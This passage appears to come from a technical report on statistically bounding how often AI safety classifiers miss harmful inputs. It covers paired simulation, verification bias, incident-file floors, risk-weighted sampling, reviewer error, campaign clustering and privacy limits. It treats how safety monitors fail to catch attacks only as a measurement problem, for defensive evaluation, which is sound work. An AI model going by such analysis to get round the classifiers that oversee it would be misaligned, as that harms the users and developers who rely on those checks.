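In the first experiment, the researchers had trained the program only to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate. They tested it on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, from five starting positions each. Each trial was scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. For each object, they also averaged the results of 100 simulated runs, 20 for each real starting position with slight changes in placement. They then repeatedly drew 60 of these objects as the real sample and added as many as 700 simulation-only objects. In a second experiment, they tested a more general program, π0, with the same number of real trials and about 2,100 additional simulations.

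| Experiment | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato-trained program | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | 0.98 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

The savings are smaller than the variance formula predicts. In the first experiment, the correction removed nearly half of the variance, which should make 60 real trials as informative as about 115 without it. The 90% confidence interval narrowed by only about 14%, from 0.187 to 0.16, which is equivalent to having roughly 82 trials. Part of the difference arises because the width of an interval that is valid for small samples depends on the possible range of the scores, and the correction widens that range.

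More simulation could not close this gap. In the second experiment, the interval stopped shrinking after about 500 additional simulations. When Badithela and colleagues reused the simulated objects to create a sample of 50,000, the interval's remaining width still depended on the 60 real trials.

The third row is the most relevant to a safety classifier. The researchers dropped the one starting position, out of four, where the robot failed most often, and the average real score rose to 98%. The simulator could no longer predict which of the remaining trials would go badly. The differences between real and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real scores did, and none of the SureSim methods beat using the real trials alone. A classifier that catches 95% to 99% of attacks has similarly few failures to predict.

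Badithela and colleagues also had to assume that their two collections of objects were alike. They took the additional objects from a public repository of 3D models, after removing kinds with no counterpart among the real objects. In the second experiment, π0 averaged 0.82 in simulation on the paired objects but 0.77 on the additional ones. If this gap reflects a true difference between the collections, it would lower the corrected estimate by almost five points. An error of that size may be tolerable when a robot succeeds four times out of five, but it would be as large as the entire miss rate in the running example.

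They also could not check the hardware intervals directly, because nobody knows the robot's true success rate. So they treated one simulator setting as reality and another as the simulation, and used 400 held-out cases to estimate the true score. In tests on artificial data, the SureSim intervals contained the true value as often as they should. Intervals from a rival method based on control variates were sometimes narrower at lower confidence levels, but in those cases they contained the true value less often than they should.

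Other robotics researchers have since adopted paired designs. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few paired real trials to calibrate simulated tests of fine manipulation.

#### Would the savings carry over to harmful inputs?

Synthetic counterparts would save as much variance for a safety classifier only if it missed originals and counterparts in largely the same pairs. If it misses 5% of each, a correlation of 0.6 means that it also misses the counterparts of 62% of the originals it misses. No study of harmful inputs described so far reports such a figure. Rewriting an original can easily remove the odd spelling or private code that caused the miss. A language model that refuses to reproduce the most harmful details would leave out exactly the cases that matter.

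The larger difference is which step takes the most effort. A robotics researcher can easily describe a thousand set-ups, but running the real robot takes much more work. For a safety classifier, the hard step is obtaining the real attack. Pairing therefore saves work that developers of safety classifiers rarely have to do. It could help in the privacy case above, or when experts must judge the outcome, such as whether an attack got usable instructions out of the whole system. A panel might then judge 60 real conversations out of several thousand, with automatic ratings for the rest.

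### The saving compared with more real positives

In the best case, a paired correction reduces variance as much as adding nρ²/(1 − ρ²) real positives, where n is the number the developer already has and ρ is the correlation. For a developer with 40 real positives, that is equivalent to 4 more at a correlation of 0.3, 13 more at 0.5 and 38 more at 0.7. Writing the counterparts, checking them and maintaining the correction makes sense only if it costs less than finding that many more real positives.

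Whether a generator is worth building depends heavily on how rare the attacks are. Suppose an expert needs two minutes to read an input. If one in 50 suspicious inputs is harmful, finding 13 more harmful ones takes about 22 hours. That is probably less work than building and validating a generator, although it helps only if the attacks found this way are representative. If the expert has to read random traffic and one input in 10,000 is harmful, finding 13 more takes over 4,000 hours, and even a modest correlation is worth having.

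Additional real positives also lower the exact bound directly. In the running example, 2 misses in 40 give a 95% upper bound of 14.9%. The bound falls to 11.4% if the classifier catches all 13 new attacks, and to 14.0% if it misses one. With so few examples, a paired correction may not lower the bound, because the versions of PPI that are valid for small samples can give looser bounds than the real data alone.

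## Can representative real harmful inputs be obtained?

More real harmful examples lower the bound on the miss rate only if they resemble the harmful inputs the service receives. The easiest ones to collect usually don't, because someone had to notice them first.

Suppose 1,000 harmful inputs arrive in a year. The classifier flags 900, and experts confirm all of them. Outside reports from users or the police reveal 20 of the 100 it misses. The developer's incident file then holds 920 real harmful inputs, of which the classifier missed 20, or 2.2%, while the true miss rate is 10%. The exact binomial upper bound for 20 misses in 920 is 3.1%, still well below the true rate. Collecting incidents for another year would bring the bound closer to 2.2%.

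We can recover the true miss rate only if we know what share of the misses the outside reports reveal, and we can't learn that share from the file. Here it is a fifth, so the 20 reported misses represent 100 in total. The same file would imply a miss rate of 4.3% if the reports revealed half of all misses, and 53% if they revealed one in fifty.

### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually send patients for a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, only after a cheaper test comes back positive. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, explain that leaving out the unexamined patients makes the test's sensitivity (the medical name for recall) look too high. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found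 verification bias in 54% of them.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cases, or 9%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so those 5 cases stand for about 50. The 50 cases with abnormal scans stand for about 67. The corrected miss rate is 50/117, or 43%.

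This correction requires knowing how many patients with normal scans had a biopsy, including the 35 who turned out to be healthy. It also requires that, among patients with the same scan result, being ill did not affect who had a biopsy. Weighted prediction-powered inference has the same requirement. Incident files don't meet the first condition, because nobody counts the unflagged inputs that people looked at and found harmless, and they rarely meet the second.

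Even when the conditions hold, the correction is unstable if the study finds few misses. With two missed cases instead of five, the corrected miss rate in the example is 23%, and with one it is 13%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the corrected sensitivity to 70%. In their simulations, 95% intervals for a related measure of accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time when a tenth of patients had the definitive examination. Examining more patients did not help unless more missed cases were found. In one simulation, 60% of patients had the examination, but almost none of them had low test scores, and the intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time.

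#### A floor for the miss rate

The incident file can still refute a claim that the miss rate is low. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, point out that every confirmed report of something the system let through is one definite miss. However selective the reports are, the true number of misses cannot be smaller than the number confirmed. If T is the number of harmful items caught and C the number of confirmed misses, then

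miss rate ≥ C/(T + C).

In the example this is 20/920, so the 2.2% is a valid lower bound on the miss rate, even though it was useless as an estimate. A developer who had promised a miss rate of at most 1% would have broken the promise, regardless of who sends in reports.

The floor is valid only if T includes every harmful item that the service caught by any means. If a second filter caught another 1,000 and the developer left them out, the floor would be too high. Some confirmed reports may also be mistaken, or may reflect a policy that changed after the input arrived, so Agarwal and colleagues reduce C by the largest share of such cases that seems possible. They also warn that finding no contradiction does not show that a system works well, since a service that makes reporting difficult will have a low floor.

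### Random samples of unflagged traffic

The direct remedy is to have people label randomly chosen inputs, whether or not the classifier flagged them. Social media companies have the same problem with posts, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that "accuracy" in this law should mean precision and recall. They built a simple keyword filter for 1.7 million comments on news sites. It removed only a third of the toxic comments but was nearly 95% accurate, because most comments were harmless and the filter did not remove them.

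Precision is easy to estimate from a sample of what the system removed. Estimating recall also requires sampling the much larger amount of material the system left up, because that is where the misses are. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, experts must label about 30,000 random inputs to find 30 harmful ones. If the true miss rate is 10%, the system will miss about three of those 30, and the standard error of the estimated miss rate will be 5.5 percentage points.

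Counting the flagged positives separately and using all 30,000 labels on unflagged traffic would still find only about three misses, and the standard error would fall only to 5.2 points. Wei and colleagues calculate that estimating a share of one in 1,000 to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes 95,941 labels. If misses make up one in 10,000 unflagged inputs, estimating their share with the same relative precision would take about ten times as many.

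To reduce the amount of labeling needed, Wei and colleagues use stratified sampling. A second classifier sorts the unflagged comments into bins by how suspicious they look, people label a random sample from each bin, and the final estimate weights each bin by its size. A poor second classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Wei and colleagues tested this on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, with 400 labels in each, and it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. The estimated recall of the communities' moderation ranged from 10% for a politics forum to 84% for one on legal advice. These recall estimates are upper limits, because Reddit's public records of removed comments are incomplete and Wei and colleagues had to count every removal as correct. Personal attacks were fairly common, making up 1.5% to 7% of visible comments.

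#### What platforms report

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* required platforms to collect data in a common format from July 2025. The format asks for recall by name. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the first reports, which cover the second half of 2025. These are some of the figures that the platforms gave for their automated moderation:

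| Platform | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 99.96% |
| Facebook | 100% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 98.7% |

These figures probably do not all measure the same thing. Facebook and Instagram share their moderation rules, staff and infrastructure, according to Trujillo and colleagues, yet their recall differs by 21 points. This may be partly because the law does not specify which content to test. Wei and colleagues note that it could be everything visible on the platform or only the items that users have reported. Recall on reported items would have the same defect as the incident file, because a harmful post that nobody noticed would not count as a miss. An AI developer who publishes a recall figure therefore needs to say how the positives entered the test set.

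### Sampling by risk score at Pinterest

Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, runs a daily version of this kind of sampling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which estimates what share of all views go to content that breaks a policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

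views × (s^γ + ε),

where s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours suspicious items, and γ = 0 ignores the score. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, which inverse weighting requires. A language model labels the selected items, and the estimate weights each one by one over its chance of selection.

In three policy areas, using the score increased the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated every estimate.

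This design works well for prevalence because most violations have high scores. The miss rate depends on the harmful inputs with low scores, which such a sample rarely includes. Suppose that about a million inputs went unflagged and 100 of them are harmful. A second model picks out the 20,000 most suspicious, which contain 50 of the misses. The other 50 are scattered among the remaining 980,000. With 30,000 labels to spend, the developer could divide them in several ways:

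| Labels on the suspicious 20,000 | Labels on the rest | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated 100 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 (as in a random sample) | 29,400 | 3 | 57 |
| 15,000 | 15,000 | 38 | 57 |
| 3,750 | 26,250 | 11 | 45 |

Splitting the labels evenly finds 38 misses instead of 3 but doesn't make the estimate of their total number more precise. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 980,000 unsuspicious inputs, of which 15,000 are labeled. In 46% of samples, those 15,000 include no misses, and the estimated miss rate is about 5% instead of 10%. If they include one miss, it counts as 65, and the estimate rises to about 11%.

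The last row shows the best possible division, which puts seven eighths of the labels on inputs that look harmless. Finding it requires knowing roughly how many misses each group contains. Wei and colleagues estimate this from a pilot sample of each bin, but a pilot of 50 inputs from the unsuspicious group would almost certainly contain no misses. When harms are rare, the developer has to guess, and it is safer to guess that the unsuspicious group contains many misses.

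The 38 misses are still useful for improving the classifier, and with known chances of selection the developer can also apply the weighted form of prediction-powered inference that Zou and colleagues describe. But positives found this way are not a random sample, so an exact binomial bound computed from them without their weights would be meaningless.

Pinterest's system also checks for estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted items and sends those items to experts. Such an item may reveal a new threat or an ambiguity in the policy, or it may be a labelling mistake.

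### When reviewers make mistakes

Language models have made it much easier to label 30,000 inputs. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day, at about 5% of the cost of human review. However, when harm is rare, even a very accurate reviewer can make enough mistakes to ruin the estimate.

Take a million inputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier flags 900 of these and misses 100. Suppose the reviewer recognises every harmful input but wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless ones as harmful. Almost all of the 999,000 harmless inputs are unflagged, so the reviewer adds about 999 false misses to the 100 real ones. The measured miss rate is

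(100 + 999)/(900 + 100 + 999) = 55%,

although the true rate is 10% and the reviewer was right 99.9% of the time.

The opposite mistake usually distorts the estimate less. If the reviewer overlooks a tenth of the misses, the measured rate falls only from 10% to 9.1%. But the reviewer may be a language model that resembles the classifier and overlooks the same inputs. If it fails to recognise 80 of the 100 misses, the measured rate falls to 2.2%, the same as in the incident file.

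#### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. Let h be the true share of harmful inputs in some group, r the reviewer's recall and f the share of harmless inputs that the reviewer wrongly marks. The share that the reviewer marks as harmful is then

h′ = r × h + f × (1 − h),

and solving for h gives

h = (h′ − f)/(r − f).

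In the example, the reviewer marks 0.11% of the unflagged inputs, r is 1 and f is 0.1%. The formula correctly gives h = 0.01%, or 100 misses in a million.

The developer has to estimate f, and a small error in that estimate can greatly change the corrected miss rate. Suppose experts check the reviewer's work on 10,000 harmless inputs and find 10 wrongly marked. The estimate of f is 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected miss rate is 41% at the low end of that interval, but at the high end the formula gives a negative number of misses, which the developer would have to treat as zero. Dobi and colleagues point out that measuring a small f precisely takes a large number of confirmed harmless examples. Pinterest reports the uncorrected figure unless f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence or the reviewer's errors become large enough to look like a real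 change.

The experts who check the reviewer also need a sample drawn the same way as the main one. If the reviewer makes more mistakes on suspicious inputs, its error rate on an ordinary test set will be wrong for the traffic being measured.

#### Expert adjudication

To estimate a miss rate, it is usually better to have experts reread every suspected miss. In a sample of 30,000 unflagged inputs, the reviewer in the example would mark about 33 as harmful, though only 3 of them are. Experts can read 33 inputs in an afternoon, after which f no longer matters.

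A developer who plans to do this should choose a first reviewer that errs toward marking inputs as harmful, because experts can remove false positives but will never see the harmful inputs that the reviewer missed. Pinterest instead tunes its language model to avoid false positives, because it uses most of the labels without expert review. Recall also depends on the choice of model. For one Pinterest policy, different language models ranged from 14 points below a single human reviewer to 4 points above. Single human reviewers were not fully reliable either, since a majority vote of three did better than one alone.

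The experts should not know whether the classifier flagged an input. Stahlmann and colleagues warn that a panel that knows the result of the test it is judging tends to overestimate the test's accuracy. An expert who knows the classifier did not flag a borderline message may be more inclined to call it harmless. The developer can prevent this by mixing flagged and unflagged inputs and hiding the scores. Both groups should also get the same kind of review. If experts confirm the flagged inputs but only a language model checks the rest, the two counts follow different standards, and the estimated miss rate can be too high or too low as a result.

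Blinding cannot correct a misunderstanding that the classifier and the reviewers share. Agarwal and colleagues note that if a company trains both on the same mistaken reading of the policy, every measurement will agree and be wrong. At least some adjudicators should therefore come from outside the team that built the classifier.

### Many messages from one campaign

The exact bound assumes that every positive is an independent draw, but attackers often send many similar messages. Suppose a developer has 200 confirmed positives, 20 from each of 10 campaigns. If the classifier misses one message in a campaign, it will probably miss others in the same campaign.

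The within-campaign correlation ρ measures this tendency. With ρ = 0.5 and an overall miss rate of 10%, a message has a 55% chance of being missed if another from its campaign was. Survey statisticians calculate how much such clustering increases the variance of an average with the design effect,

1 + (b − 1) × ρ,

where b is the number of messages in each campaign. Here it is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 200 messages therefore carry about as much information as 200/10.5 = 19 independent positives. If the classifier misses none of them, the 95% upper bound is about 15%. Treating the messages as independent would give 1.5%.

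Unequal campaign sizes reduce the effective sample size further. With ρ = 0.5, if one campaign sent 110 of the 200 messages and the other nine sent 10 each, the design effect would be 33, and the messages would be worth only about six independent ones. Collecting more messages from known campaigns hardly helps, because at this ρ ten campaigns can never be worth more than 20 independent messages, however many each one sends.

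The developer cannot estimate ρ well from ten campaigns. A cautious alternative is to pick one message at random from each, which gives 10 positives and an upper bound of 26% if the classifier catches them all. But the resulting miss rate counts each campaign equally, however many messages it has. If the classifier misses everything from the campaign with 110 messages and catches everything else, it misses 55% of messages but only 10% of campaigns. The first figure describes how much harmful material gets through, and the second describes how many groups of attackers succeed. A developer who makes a safety claim should state which of these rates it refers to.

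Clustering also affects how the developer divides data between training and calibration. If messages from the same campaign appear in both sets, the classifier will be tested on near-copies of its training data, and the measured miss rate will be too low. The developer should put each campaign entirely in one set.

### Estimating misses from two channels

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A developer could try the same with two separate channels that uncover missed inputs, such as user reports and an internal investigations team. If the first finds n₁ misses, the second finds n₂, and k appear in both, then the estimated total is

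n₁ × n₂/k.

Suppose users report 20 misses, investigators find 25, and 5 are on both lists. The investigators found a quarter of the misses that users reported. If they also found a quarter of the misses that users didn't report, there are 100 misses in total.

This capture-recapture estimate requires that finding a miss through one channel does not change its chance of being found through the other. Missed attacks are unlikely to meet this condition, because those that are easy for users to notice are also easy for investigators to notice. Suppose that half of the 100 misses leave visible traces, and that users report 40% of these while investigators find 50%. Neither channel finds the other half. The lists again contain 20 and 25 misses, but now 10 are in both, and the estimate is 50. It includes only the misses that leave visible traces, so the estimated miss rate is 5.3% instead of 10%.

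Agarwal and colleagues reject the method for a similar problem, estimating how many posts a platform wrongly removed. An obvious mistake is more likely both to fail an audit and to prompt an appeal, so the two lists overlap too much. They also expect the estimate to be very unstable. In the first example, an overlap of 3 instead of 5 would raise the estimated total from 100 to 167.

The condition would hold by design if one of the channels were a random sample of traffic. But a random sample can estimate the number of misses by itself, and if it found three misses in 30,000 labels, usually none of them would also appear in the user reports. The two lists are more useful for raising the lower bound on the miss rate. In the second example they contain 35 different confirmed misses, so the miss rate is at least 35/935, or 3.7%.

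### Legal and privacy limits

Even when a developer can find real harmful inputs, the law may prohibit keeping them. For example, possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in most countries, so a developer generally cannot store it as a calibration set. Detecting it in private messages also raises privacy questions. The EU created a temporary exception to its privacy rules for messaging services that search for such material, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2916* (2024) sets out a standard form for their reports on the personal data they process.

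A developer who must delete the material can record the classifier's scores before doing so. The scores of 59 confirmed positives are enough to set a threshold for the current classifier, but the developer could not run a new classifier on the deleted material. An organisation with legal permission to hold the material could run the new classifier on it and return only the scores.

Weapons information is easier to store but hard to share. A real request may contain technical details that help another reader build a weapon, and few people have both the expertise to judge it and permission to see it. These requests are also among the rarest, so developers are less likely to obtain a representative sample for this category than for any other.

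Randomly sampling private conversations also reduces users' privacy. With one harmful input in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 includes about 29,970 messages from people who did nothing wrong. Pinterest's example is only partly relevant because it samples content that users have already seen on the platform, but its safeguards could also be used for private conversations. Pinterest gives reviewers and the language model the content without the user's identity, restricts access to the tables, and deletes the data after a set period. It uses the labels only for measurement, never to punish a user.

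These protections can conflict with good measurement. Removing all user identifiers makes it hard to tell which messages came from the same campaign, so the developer should replace the identifiers with a campaign code. If some customers' contracts forbid logging, the sample represents only the remaining traffic, and an attacker who knows this may prefer the unlogged service.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about misuse they have found and stopped. These reports help red-teamers write realistic tests, but they describe only selected cases that the companies detected, so an outsider cannot calculate a miss rate from them.

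### What to record about each real positive

Whether a set of real positives can support a bound depends on facts that the developer has to write down when each one arrives. Agarwal and colleagues list what another analyst would need to reconstruct a moderation statistic, and Pinterest stores a similar record for every daily run. Adapted to a single real positive, the minimum record would be:

| Record | Why the developer needs it |
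|---|---|
| How it came to light: random sample, classifier flag, user report or investigation | Only positives from a known sampling design can support a bound |
| Its chance of selection | The estimate weights it by one over this number |
| Date, service and harm category | Attacks change, and a bound applies only to similar traffic |
| Classifier version, score and threshold when it arrived | Shows whether it was a miss at the time |
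| Policy version, who confirmed it, and whether they knew the classifier's result | Makes it possible to find and correct labelling errors |
| Campaign code | Prevents near-copies from counting as independent |
| Any use in training, prompt writing or choosing between classifiers | A positive used in this way cannot also test the result |
| What the developer kept: the full text, a rewritten version or only the score | Determines whether a new classifier can be tested on it |

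The chance of selection is the entry most likely to be missing, and nobody can reconstruct it later. Without it, a developer who inherits 40 confirmed attacks cannot use them to show that the miss rate is very low. The developer can still use them to refute that claim, but only if the count of caught attacks is complete.
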